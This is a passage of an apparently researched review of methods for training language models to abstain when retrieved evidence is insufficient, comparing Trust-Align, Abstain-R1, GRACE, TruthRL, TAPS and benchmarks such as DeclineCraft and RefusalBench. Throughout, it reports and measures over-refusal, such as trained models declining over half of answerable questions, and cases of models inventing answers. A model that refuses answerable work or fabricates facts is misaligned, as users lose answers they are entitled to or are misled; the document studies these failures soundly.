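| QAMPARI | 62% | 14% | 85% | 35% |
| ELI5 | 74% | 36% | 90% | 63% |

Ground-GRPO refused fewer answerable questions, but the extra answers weren't always good. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, its correctness score was 13.9%, compared with 56.6% for SFT. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward leads models to give only one or two answers they are confident in. Exact matching also penalises small differences in wording.

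Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1% to 4% of the questions before training and all of them afterwards. The first stage may have caused this, because it contains only answerable questions and so never rewards a refusal. If the model had stopped refusing by the second stage, there were no refusals left to reward. Starting with SFT avoided the problem. Qwen3-4B answered 99.6% of the ASQA questions with Ground-GRPO alone, but 68.0% with SFT first, close to the 64% that were answerable. Its refusal score with both was 62.9%, only slightly above the 61.3% from SFT alone, so most of the improvement came from imitation during SFT.

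### Reasoning and training in stages

Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points in models that write out their reasoning before answering, and 7.0 points in models that answer directly. Much of the difference came from better refusals, whereas the models that answer directly improved mainly in their citations.

The reasoning models also earned a higher Trust-Score with both training stages than with the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons. Sim and colleagues argue that learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once produces a noisy training signal. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, the Qwen3-8B reasoning model trained with only the second stage abstained on about 25% of the unanswerable questions and 7% of the answerable ones, as calculated from its published scores. With both stages, the rates were 57% and 27%, so correct abstention more than doubled,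 but over-refusal nearly quadrupled.

A model's written reasoning does not always agree with its response. One model trained with Ground-GRPO produced reasoning that named Josef Bican as the top scorer in world football, with 805 goals, and cited sources, but its response was an apology for not finding an answer. Sim and colleagues tried adding a reward for reasoning that an entailment model judged to support the final decision. Agreement between reasoning and decision improved by 8% on average, but Trust-Score fell in five of six comparisons, by an average of 1.2%.

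*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which models notice that a problem lacks necessary information but keep trying to solve it. Its method has the model state whether the problem is answerable before starting, and rewards agreement between this verdict and the model's final behaviour. The main part of the reward gives 1 point for a correct solution or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong solution or an answer to an unanswerable problem, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable one. Solving then has the higher expected reward when s > 1/(2 + a), so the penalty for needless abstention produces the same preference for answering as GRACE's separate reward for the verdict. The method was designed for reasoning problems without retrieved documents, but developers could use the same scoring for retrieval.

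### What the evidence labels cost

Outcome rewards require only a question and its answer, while these methods require information about what each context contains. GRACE requires the most detail, because its content score compares quotes with sentences that annotators marked as evidence. It needs only about a tenth as many annotated questions as earlier methods, which Zhao and colleagues count as an advantage, but they also name its dependence on these annotations as a main limitation. HotpotQA and QASPER already came with them, but a company would have to create them for its own documents.

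Rajapakse and de Rijke's reward requires knowing only which documents support each answer, but it also runs two scoring models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Ground-GRPO needs known answers, labels for whether the documents support them, and an entailment model to check citations.

Labels can also come from the model's own success. *TRIO* (2026) samples 16 answers to each question with its context. If all 16 are correct, the context counts as sufficient, and if all 16 are wrong, it counts as insufficient. *TRIO* uses these labels to train a separate judge by SFT to decide when a system can stop searching. The method needs no marked passages, but it leaves out mixed cases, where training may help a judge most. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all 16 answers would be correct only about 19% of the time. The labels also fit the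 combined standard better than the context-only one, since a model that remembers "CERN" could answer correctly 16 times when given the web-server passage.

A sufficiency label can also help improve the search itself. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) uses the sufficiency of the retrieved documents as part of a reward for better searching and reasoning. This differs from rewarding the model for correctly saying that the documents are insufficient.

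Labels that are easy to produce carry a further risk, because a reward for the right verdict also rewards any shortcut that predicts the label. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that removing evidence to create insufficient contexts can leave clues in the position of the evidence or in the words it shares with the question. GRACE could create such a clue when it builds contexts, because it adds any missing supporting passage in the last places. However, its main tests used ordinary search results, so a model that had learned only this clue should have done badly on them.

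Chen, Hua and Xiao propose judging whether the context is sufficient before the answering model runs. Their detector, RINSE, takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on a single graphics processor. It scored 0.837 across six datasets at ranking sufficient contexts above insufficient ones, compared with 0.784 for a leading commercial model and 0.5 for chance. Such a detector avoids generating answers that the system would withhold, and it leaves the answering model unchanged. However, no single signal the researchers tested worked on every dataset.

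## How many answerable questions do trained models refuse?

Most of the methods so far raised correct abstention, but many of them also raised over-refusal. For example, a model trained with Rajapakse and de Rijke's full method refused 28% of questions even when it received only the supporting documents, compared with 10% before training. Such a model may have become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or it may just refuse more questions of both kinds.

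### Telling judgement from reluctance

A graph can separate models that abstain only when evidence is missing from models that refuse too often. Each model is a point, with the share of answerable questions it attempts on the horizontal axis and its correct abstention rate on the vertical axis. A perfect model is in the top right corner, and a model that refuses everything is in the top left.

Suppose a model attempts 90% of the answerable questions and abstains on 50% of the unanswerable ones. Now flip a coin before each of its answers and replace the answer with a refusal if the coin lands heads. The model then attempts 45% of the answerable questions and abstains on 75% of the unanswerable ones. Correct abstention has risen by 25 points, although the coin knows nothing about the questions. In general, replacing a random share f of a model's answers changes its attempt rate a and its correct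 abstention rate d to

a′ = a(1 − f) and d′ = d + f(1 − d).

These points form a straight line from the model's starting position to the top left corner. If training moves a model along this line, the model has only become more reluctant to answer.

A point above the line shows some judgement, but the training may not have created it. The untrained model may already have been able to recognise weak evidence, and a stricter prompt might have been enough to make it abstain. A harder test is whether the trained model does better than developers could manage without training, either by prompting the same model differently or by choosing another model.

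### DeclineCraft

*DeclineCraft* allows this comparison for several released models. It has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. Models can search 2,642 pages of a Minecraft wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the unanswerable questions are about facts from pages created after that date. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The search finds pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own number of armor points, but the wiki had no page on the copper version until July 2025.

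One language model wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions the same way. It invented a short scene based on the older pages, such as a player riding across the plains, then added a question about a fact from an older or a newer page. A second model checked that the older pages contained the answer to each answerable question and lacked it for each unanswerable one. The researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and removed 21 malformed ones.

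The benchmark uses the combined standard, so a model may answer from memory, and some models may have learned the newer facts in training. To check, the researchers asked the unanswerable questions without any documents. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, scored 19.8%, although its training data ended before any of the newer pages existed. The researchers conclude that it guessed from the game's older rules, and they found no sign that other models had memorised the newer pages.

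A response counts as a correct abstention only if the model acknowledges that it lacks the information. Claiming that copper horse armor does not exist counts as a failure, because neither the model's documents nor its memory can establish this. For the answerable questions, three judge models grade each answer and give half credit if it is partly correct.

The researchers tested 27 general models, some both with and without extended reasoning, making 40 configurations. Giving them five retrieved passages raised the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3% and the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. Both rates rose in 33 of the 40 configurations, so a system can improve at abstaining correctly without attempting fewer questions.

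### The test of trained models

The researchers then tested three models trained to abstain. Two are released Trust-Align models, which Song and colleagues trained with preference pairs to answer only from documents. The third is the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), trained to say what information is missing whenever it abstains. For example, if a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the model should abstain and say that y is undefined.

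Abstain-R1 first learned to imitate about 4,600 worked examples and then trained with GRPO on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for the correct format, its reward is:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly says what is missing |

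Let s be the probability that a question is answerable, a the model's chance of answering it correctly if it is, and m the reward it expects for abstaining if it isn't. Answering then has the higher expected reward when

s > m/(1 + a + m).

If a is 0.5 and m is 0.65, the threshold is about 30%, so the penalty for needless abstention encourages the model to answer in doubtful cases.

The table shows how the trained models, their untrained versions and two strong general models did on DeclineCraft. The attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

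| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained, with Abstain-R1's prompt template | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
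| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

Both Trust-Align models refused more than half of the answerable questions, and their accuracy fell by more than half. They did better than random refusal, which at the same attempt rate would have raised correct abstention to only 71% for the 3B model and 81% for the 7B model.

Much of that advantage seems to have been available without training, at least for the 3B model. Abstain-R1's template alone raised the untrained model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. If the model then also refused questions at random until its attempt rate fell to Trust-Align's 43.6%, its correct abstention would reach 86%. Trust-Align's 89.3% (95% interval 85.3% to 92.3%) is only slightly better.

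The evidence of improved judgement is stronger for Abstain-R1. Compared with the untrained model using the same template, it abstained correctly on 12 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and attempted only 2.8 points fewer of the answerable ones. Coin flips that gave the same attempt rate would have led to correct abstention on 77% of the unanswerable questions, instead of 87.7%. There were 300 unanswerable questions, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

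DeclineCraft concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between correct abstention rate and attempt rate, not beyond it. It bases this on a frontier, the highest correct abstention rate that any of the 40 other configurations reached at or above a given attempt rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate while attempting more questions. The Trust-Align models exceed the frontier by at most 2 points, and they attempt far fewer questions than any other configuration.

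This comparison is useful to a developer choosing among finished models, but it is a harsh test of a training method because the frontier consists of the best results from 27 models, many of them much larger or newer than Qwen2.5-3B. A 3-billion-parameter model that comes close to the frontier may have improved a great deal from its starting point, as Abstain-R1 seems to have done.

### Does the difference in standards excuse the refusals?

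DeclineCraft arguably tests Trust-Align by the wrong rule. Song and colleagues trained Trust-Align to the context-only standard, under which a model should refuse whenever the retrieved passages lack the answer, but DeclineCraft counts those refusals as mistakes. DeclineCraft acknowledges that its test measures how well the method carries over to a different setting.

Missing evidence doesn't explain most of the refusals. For 91.0% of the answerable questions, the five retrieved passages included the one the question was written from, leaving 63 questions without it. Trust-Align 3B refused 395 answerable questions. Even if those included all 63, it also refused 332 of the other 637, or 52%. For the 7B model, the corresponding minimum is 53%. Some passages may require an inference that a strict reader would reject, but probably not half of them.

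The untrained models' results also suggest that many of the refused questions were answerable from the passages. Given the same passages, the untrained 3B and 7B models scored 43.2% and 52.4%, respectively, on the questions that their trained versions refused. Memory probably accounts for little of these scores, since two 4B models scored only 12.3% and 14.7% on the answerable questions when given no documents.

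The Trust-Align model did refuse harder questions somewhat more often. The published figures imply that the untrained 3B model scored about 57% on the questions its trained version attempted, compared with 43.2% on those it refused. For larger models, however, the refused questions were hardly harder than the rest. The 40 other configurations averaged 65.7% on the refused questions and 68.5% on all answerable questions.

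A separate experiment shows when the defence does hold. The researchers gave nine model configurations only the top-ranked passage for each question and told them to answer from it alone. The models refused 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they refused 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

Many of those refusals were correct under the context-only standard, because the retrieved passage was the question's source in only 46% of cases. A model that followed the instruction perfectly might have had to refuse about half of the answerable questions. But a configuration that refused 78% must have refused some questions whose source passage it had. The context-only standard can therefore lead a model to refuse many answerable questions when the search is weak. With five passages, however, the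 search was good enough that missing evidence can't explain most of Trust-Align's refusals.

The prompt remains a possible cause. Abstain-R1 answered with the template from its own training, while the Trust-Align models had to use DeclineCraft's prompt.

### GRACE's tests of Trust-Align

Tests by Zhao and colleagues avoid the dispute over standards because they classified questions as answerable based only on the retrieved passages. They compared GRACE with three released Trust-Align models and a Qwen3-4B that they trained with Trust-Align themselves. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, then the share of answerable questions on which a judge model accepted its answer.

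| Model | QASPER: abstained / correct | HotpotQA: abstained / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.23% / 78.83% | 60.78% / 89.53% |
| Qwen3-4B with Trust-Align | 60.96% / 36.83% | 96.57% / 11.49% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 80.88% / 41.17% | 67.16% / 44.59% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 88.45% / 33.67% | 86.76% / 24.32% |
| Trust-Align 8B | 97.61% / 9.67% | 88.73% / 22.64% |

On QASPER, the 8B model abstained on 245 of the 251 unanswerable questions (98%) but gave accepted answers to only 116 of the 1,200 answerable ones (10%). A model that refused every question would have scored 100% and 0%. On HotpotQA, applying Trust-Align to Qwen3-4B raised correct abstention by 36 points and lowered correct answers by 78 points.

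Zhao and colleagues call this over-alignment, meaning that the models became too cautious. But their figures count an answer that the judge rejected the same as a refusal, so they don't show how many answerable questions each model refused. Trust-Align produces long answers with citations, and the judge may have accepted these less readily than short ones.

The test conditions may also have put Trust-Align at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues used its original prompt template but added three worked examples, including one refusal, as they did for every competing method. They also supplied three passages per question, although Trust-Align was trained with five.

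The published table contains at least one clear error. It lists the 7B model's balanced accuracy (the average of its two rates) on QASPER as 38.41%, but 88.45% and 33.67% average 61.06%. The figure for DeepSeek's general chat model is off by less, at 69.57% instead of 70.72%. Both models' overall accuracy figures agree with their separate rates, so the mistakes are probably in the averages.

Researchers with a competing method are not neutral testers, but their results agree in direction with DeclineCraft's, which another team obtained using different questions and scoring. Song and colleagues had also found substantial over-refusal in their own tests.

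### Setting abstention at use

Developers can also have the model answer every question and use a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold, as Joren and colleagues did with their filter. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with training a model to abstain. It defines coverage as the share of questions a system answers, and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong.

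Models with different coverage are hard to compare. One that answers 5% of questions will usually make fewer errors than one that answers 80%, even if it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold. The researchers therefore set the system's confidence threshold so that its coverage matches the trained model's, then compare their risks.

At coverage c, they split the risk into

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

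Here r₀ is the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. G_ans, which rises as the model answers better, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, which rises as the model gets better at judging when to abstain, is the share of questions the trained model declines to answer that the original model gets wrong.

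They applied this to TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method with a three-valued reward, and to the same model before training, combined with a confidence threshold. They measured confidence with semantic entropy, sampling ten extra answers, grouping them by meaning and treating disagreement as uncertainty. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA are converted here from the published rates into counts per 1,000 questions. Both systems answered 727.

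| | TruthRL | Untrained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before abstention | 398 | 398 |
| Corrected by training (net) | 45 | 0 |
| Withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 118 | 161 |
| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

TruthRL gave 43 fewer wrong answers than the threshold, but it was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Its whole advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Averaged over three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL refused were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. Weaker confidence scores did much worse, with 59.5% when the score was the average probability of the answer's words.

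If the advantage comes from better answers, developers could train for accuracy alone and have the model abstain when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). It uses the same two-valued reward that made TruthRL's comparison models answer almost everything. Its most reliable confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

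The table compares the average risk of three methods with that of probe-based threshold systems at the same coverage. UCPO is a later method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

| Method compared | Its own risk | Untrained model with threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

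On average, a threshold on the untrained model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Competing with TruthRL also required accuracy training, and the result was close. Across three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. It won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B and 8 of 18 on the other two models, which suggests that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL, with a clear advantage on one model.

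TAPS is easier to adjust, since changing its threshold requires no retraining. TruthRL's three rewards produced coverage within 5 points of each other in eight of nine settings. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1, the same as for a wrong answer, to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, but further increases had little consistent effect. Group normalisation may explain the drop, as it can give small rewards a large effect. However, the reward gave Wei and colleagues better control over abstention when they supplied documents.

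Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests without documents and name retrieval as a next step. Their findings therefore don't show that a threshold would match abstention training when the model must judge whether its context is sufficient. Their confidence scores estimate whether an answer is correct, which suits the combined standard. Under the context-only standard, a confidently remembered "CERN" would pass the threshold even if no passage supported it, so the system would also need a sufficiency label like the one in Joren and colleagues' filter.

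### How costly is a wrong answer?

A developer with an adjustable threshold still has to choose a setting. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. The published results for TAPS on TriviaQA, with Qwen3-8B and a probe, cover several threshold settings for a single model. The table converts four of these results into counts per 1,000 questions and shows the total score under three possible penalties for a wrong answer.

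| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 446 | 14 | 432 | 404 | **306** |
| 60% | 567 | 35 | 532 | **462** | 217 |
| 77% | 664 | 103 | **561** | 355 | −366 |
| 79% | 674 | 117 | 557 | 323 | −496 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the last row is best because it has the most correct answers. If the penalty is 10 points, the developer should accept a model that refuses more than half the questions, including many it could have answered correctly. Going from 46% to 60% coverage adds 121 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 6 points.

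If the confidence scores are reliable probabilities of being correct, the break-even formula for outcome rewards directly gives thresholds of 50%, 75% and 91% for the three wrong-answer penalties in the table. A model trained to abstain gives only one combination of correct and incorrect answers. TruthRL with a reward of 0 for abstaining answered 78% of the same questions, 661 correctly and 121 incorrectly per 1,000. With a penalty of 10 per wrong answer, it would score −549. A developer could add a threshold to make the model answer fewer questions, but this wouldn't recover answers that it never produced.

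The same scoring can be used to compare the small models in DeclineCraft. This calculation treats the accuracy scores as shares of correct answers and counts any response to an unanswerable question as wrong unless the model abstains.

| Model | Correct, per 1,000 questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 344 | 532 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 314 | 234 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 159 | 178 |

The untrained model is the best of the three if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.1 points. Above that, Abstain-R1 is best. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 points, all three score below zero and a system that refuses everything would do better. Trust-Align 3B is never the best, whatever the penalty. Of its 178 wrong answers, 146 were to answerable questions, and its many extra refusals removed too few of those errors to make up for the correct answers it lost.

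## Does trained abstention carry over to new prompts, subjects and kinds of missing evidence?

*DeclineCraft* tested the Trust-Align models with a new prompt, a new subject and a new style of question at once, so its results don't show which change made the models refuse so much. Other experiments change fewer conditions at a time, but some leave out either the documents or the abstention training, which limits what can be concluded from them about a retrieval system.

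### A prompt without the instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a small Xiaomi model, to refuse questions that have no answer. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one. The training questions included trivia and mathematics problems, and a quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

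In the main tests, training made Qwen3-4B refuse more unanswerable questions. Its refusal rate rose from 53.9% to 96.5% on Self-Aware, a set of unanswerable general questions, and from 5.5% to 74.2% on unanswerable mathematics problems. The model also answered more trivia questions correctly (45.4%, up from 33.7%), so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, and the other half did not. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. They conclude that the model's ability to refuse depends on the instruction and advise developers to include it in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's message.

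The interpretation of this result depends on whether "I don't know" also earned 0.1 points in the uninstructed half of the training, which the paper doesn't specify. If it did, the model failed to learn a behavior that was rewarded. If it earned nothing, the model learned the rewarded behavior, which was to refuse when told to and otherwise answer.

Even a reward of 0.1 may have had no effect if the model, like Granite on open-ended mathematics, almost never refused during training when the prompt lacked the instruction. Developers can check this by counting refusals early in training, separately for prompts with and without the instruction.

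The unanswerable test questions also came without documents. A passage about 404 errors that names no laboratory gives a model a visible reason to abstain, so the instruction may matter less in a retrieval system. The instruction probably still matters, because Abstain-R1's prompt template alone more than doubled how often an untrained model correctly abstained on DeclineCraft. Rajapakse and de Rijke also caution that a model trained to write a fixed refusal code inside answer tags may not refuse as reliably in open-ended conversation.

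### From short answers to long ones

Wang and colleagues report a more successful transfer to long answers. On FactScore, which tests long factual answers written from memory, the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the questions and MiMo about 20%, instead of making unsupported claims. The researchers attribute these refusals to caution the models learned from short questions.

However, the models also trained on long answers with a reward that may have favoured refusals directly, so the refusals on FactScore may come from that training. A judge model gave an answer 1 point if every sentence that needed support had it, and 0 otherwise, and the method then deducted up to 0.2 for saying too little. The judge's instructions exempted disclaimers from needing support, so a plain refusal would probably have scored about 0.8, while a detailed answer with one false claim scored 0.

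### A new subject

Zhao and colleagues tested whether GRACE's training carries over from one dataset to another. Their table doesn't name the datasets, but its percentages match HotpotQA's question counts, so the model must have been trained on QASPER's questions about research papers. The results below compare the transferred model with an untrained Qwen3-4B and one trained on HotpotQA itself. Each cell gives the correct abstention rate, then the share of all 500 questions with the right outcome.

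| Search method | Untrained | Trained on QASPER | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic search | 60.8% / 77.8% | 59.3% / 78.0% | 66.2% / 81.2% |
| BM25 | 57.2% / 72.4% | 60.1% / 73.2% | 61.1% / 75.2% |
| Semantic search, then re-sorting | 59.8% / 85.0% | 55.2% / 83.6% | 62.1% / 86.9% |

On HotpotQA, the transferred model had the right outcome on 78.3% of questions and the untrained model on 78.4%, averaged over three search methods. The transferred model did better with two of the methods, by less than a point each, but not with the third. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as robust, saying that it loses about 2 points of accuracy compared with the model trained on HotpotQA and still outperforms the untrained one. On QASPER, the same training had raised correct abstention from 42% to 75%, but almost none of that improvement appears on HotpotQA.

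The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transferred model because the untrained model's prompt had three worked examples from HotpotQA, including a refusal, while the trained models' prompts had none. Even training on HotpotQA itself added only 11 correct abstentions with semantic search, so little gain could be expected from training on QASPER. The reverse test, training on HotpotQA and testing on QASPER, would be more informative because the untrained model did much worse on QASPER, but the paper doesn't report it.

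The form of the answers carried over much better. With semantic search, the untrained model's answers exactly matched the known answer on 17.6% of the answerable questions, compared with 64.5% for the model trained on research papers and 65.2% for the one trained on HotpotQA. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, but training on research papers apparently taught the model to give short answers on other subjects too. It did not noticeably improve the model's judgement of whether the evidence was there.

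Changing the number of passages from the five used in training seems less harmful. With semantic search on HotpotQA, the model trained on that dataset abstained correctly 66.2% of the time with three passages and 70.9% to 74.1% of the time with four to six. When a second model re-sorted the search results, correct abstention fell to 50% with five or six passages. But the evidence was found so often that only 26 questions were unanswerable with five passages and 20 with six, too few for a reliable rate.

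### Answers that the documents only imply

The type of question may matter more than the subject. Rajapakse and de Rijke trained Llama-3.2-3B only on BeerQA, where every answer is a short piece of text, and tested it on three other datasets with different types of answer. The table gives each rate before and after training with their full method.

| Test set | Type of answer | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals, supporting documents only | Wrong refusals, distractors added |
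|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA | Short text | 68.3% → 95.8% | 7.48% → 8.76% | 9.87% → 16.24% |
| BioASQ | Yes/no or short text | 48.3% → 69.9% | 12.31% → 17.96% | 11.60% → 15.47% |
| PubMedQA | Yes/no/maybe | 72.3% → 96.2% | 10.80% → 31.60% | 29.20% → 27.80% |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no | 61.7% → 99.3% | 9.17% → 54.58% | 17.24% → 85.58% |

Trained abstention carried over to a new subject on the two biomedical sets, BioASQ and PubMedQA. With distractors added, the difference between the model's correct and wrong refusal rates rose from 37 to 54 points on BioASQ and from 43 to 68 on PubMedQA. This difference would be zero for a model that ignored the evidence. Some of the gain may only reflect better use of the required answer tags.

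On StrategyQA, the difference fell from 53 points to 45 with supporting documents alone. In that setting, the trained model refused far more often but distinguished less well between questions with and without evidence. With distractors, the difference fell from 44 points to 14, but this drop is uncertain because the 85.58% figure is doubtful.

StrategyQA's answers have to be inferred. For example, one question might be whether the emperor Hadrian could have read a printed book. One passage gives the year he died and another gives the date of the first printed books, but neither contains the word "no". In BeerQA, a model can do well by checking whether the passages contain a phrase that fits the question. If the model learned that check, it would find no such phrase in the Hadrian passages and refuse to answer.

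The other results with supporting documents fit this explanation. Wrong refusals rose by only 1 point on BeerQA and 6 on BioASQ, where some answers are short texts, but by 21 on PubMedQA and 45 on StrategyQA, which have no short-text answers. But with distractors, wrong refusals on PubMedQA fell slightly, so the type of answer can't be the whole explanation. Rajapakse and de Rijke consider some loss of accuracy acceptable in high-stakes fields if it avoids unsupported answers.

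### Contradictory and ambiguous documents

So far, the only defect in the evidence has been that something is missing. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested six kinds of defect:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks for a company's chief executive, whom the passage doesn't name. |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. |
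| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist. |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives only two people's salaries. |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which of two paintings is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their dimensions. |

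Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the uncertainty is slight enough that a competent model should resolve it and answer, so these cases test for over-refusal. At medium intensity, the defect is clear and the model should refuse. At high intensity, the defect is severe, often a logical paradox.

The researchers started with 100 answerable questions from Natural Questions and 100 from GaRAGe, a dataset that supplies several documents per question. They used language models to rewrite the questions and documents according to 176 instructions, and included in the benchmark only the versions that passed checks by all the verifying models. This produced 1,600 single-document cases and 1,506 multi-document cases. A human expert checked 180 cases from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases.

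The models had to either answer or give the refusal code for the defect. A refusal with the wrong code counted as an error. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on the single-document set, at 73.0%, but its score fell to 36.1% on the multi-document set, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These were leading models of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Detecting a defect and naming it were separate skills. On the single-document set, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the defect correctly only 54.1% of the time. It also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered, so much of its success at detection came from refusing most questions, answerable or not. Across models, a quarter of all responses gave "missing information" as the reason, although at most a sixth of the cases called for it. Models often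 chose it when the real problem was ambiguity or the level of detail.

Even when a model is right to refuse, giving the wrong reason can mislead the user. Someone told that information is missing may search for another document when the problem is that two documents they already have disagree.

### Why deleting passages may not be enough

Most methods for making unanswerable training examples remove the supporting passages. Let n be the number of conflicting answers that the documents support. In these training sets, n is normally 1 when the evidence is present and 0 when it has been deleted, and two different rules fit every label:

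- Answer if n is at least 1.
- Answer if n is exactly 1.

Both rules earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the second. They differ only when n is 2 or more, for example when one passage places Room 404 at CERN and another places it at MIT. The model would then answer under the first rule and abstain under the second. The same would happen if a question asked for someone's birthplace and the documents described two people with that name.

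Training with distractors might even encourage the first rule. Many answerable training examples mix the supporting passages with unhelpful ones, which rewards the model for finding one supported answer and ignoring the rest. The model could then treat a passage that contradicts the answer as another distractor.

Training on deleted passages should carry over better to questions at the wrong level of detail. For these questions, the evidence lacks the needed fact but contains a similar one, as a good distractor does. These are predictions, since Muhamed and colleagues trained no models and tested none of the abstention methods.

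Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The DPO versions had higher refusal accuracy at every size, with the largest improvement, a factor of 3.4, at 7 billion parameters. They conclude that models can learn selective refusal through training, but even the largest DPO version, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 19.3%. Both versions are general-purpose models, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on one defect helps with another. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than a point.

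Developers could add the other defects directly to their training data. To make a contradiction, they could copy a supporting passage, change the answer in the copy and keep both. Labelling contexts by reading them would also help, because contradictory documents already count as insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context. However, Muhamed and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples from their generator could score well by learning the patterns of the edits.

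### Searching again

A system that searches several times changes its evidence as it goes. *DeclineCraft* tested how this affects abstention by giving models five passages and letting them request up to two more rounds of search if they judged the passages insufficient. Across 40 configurations, mean correct abstention fell from 56.4% with a single search to 46.4% when more were allowed. The fall was statistically significant in 30 configurations, and none improved significantly. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

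One unanswerable question concerns the types of a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which the game added after the wiki snapshot. Without documents, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly said that the passages didn't contain the answer. Further searches turned up a more misleading page, about the Magma Cube, and the model then claimed that this creature was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and listed its three sizes.

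More text may explain part of the decline. For 11 models, the researchers also ran a single search that returned ten passages. Correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated search. But repeated search also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model judges whether its context is enough to answer, so this comparison can't separate the causes. The prompt for that step doesn't instruct the model to consider whether it should answer at all.

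More elaborate search pipelines also seemed to reduce abstention. For 12 models, correct abstention averaged 54.7% with the benchmark's standard search and 49.8% after the researchers added rewritten queries and a second model to re-sort the results. It fell for every model, although few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Plain BM25 had the highest average, at 59.4%, but led to fewer correct answers. These results suggest that developers should retest abstention after upgrading the search component.

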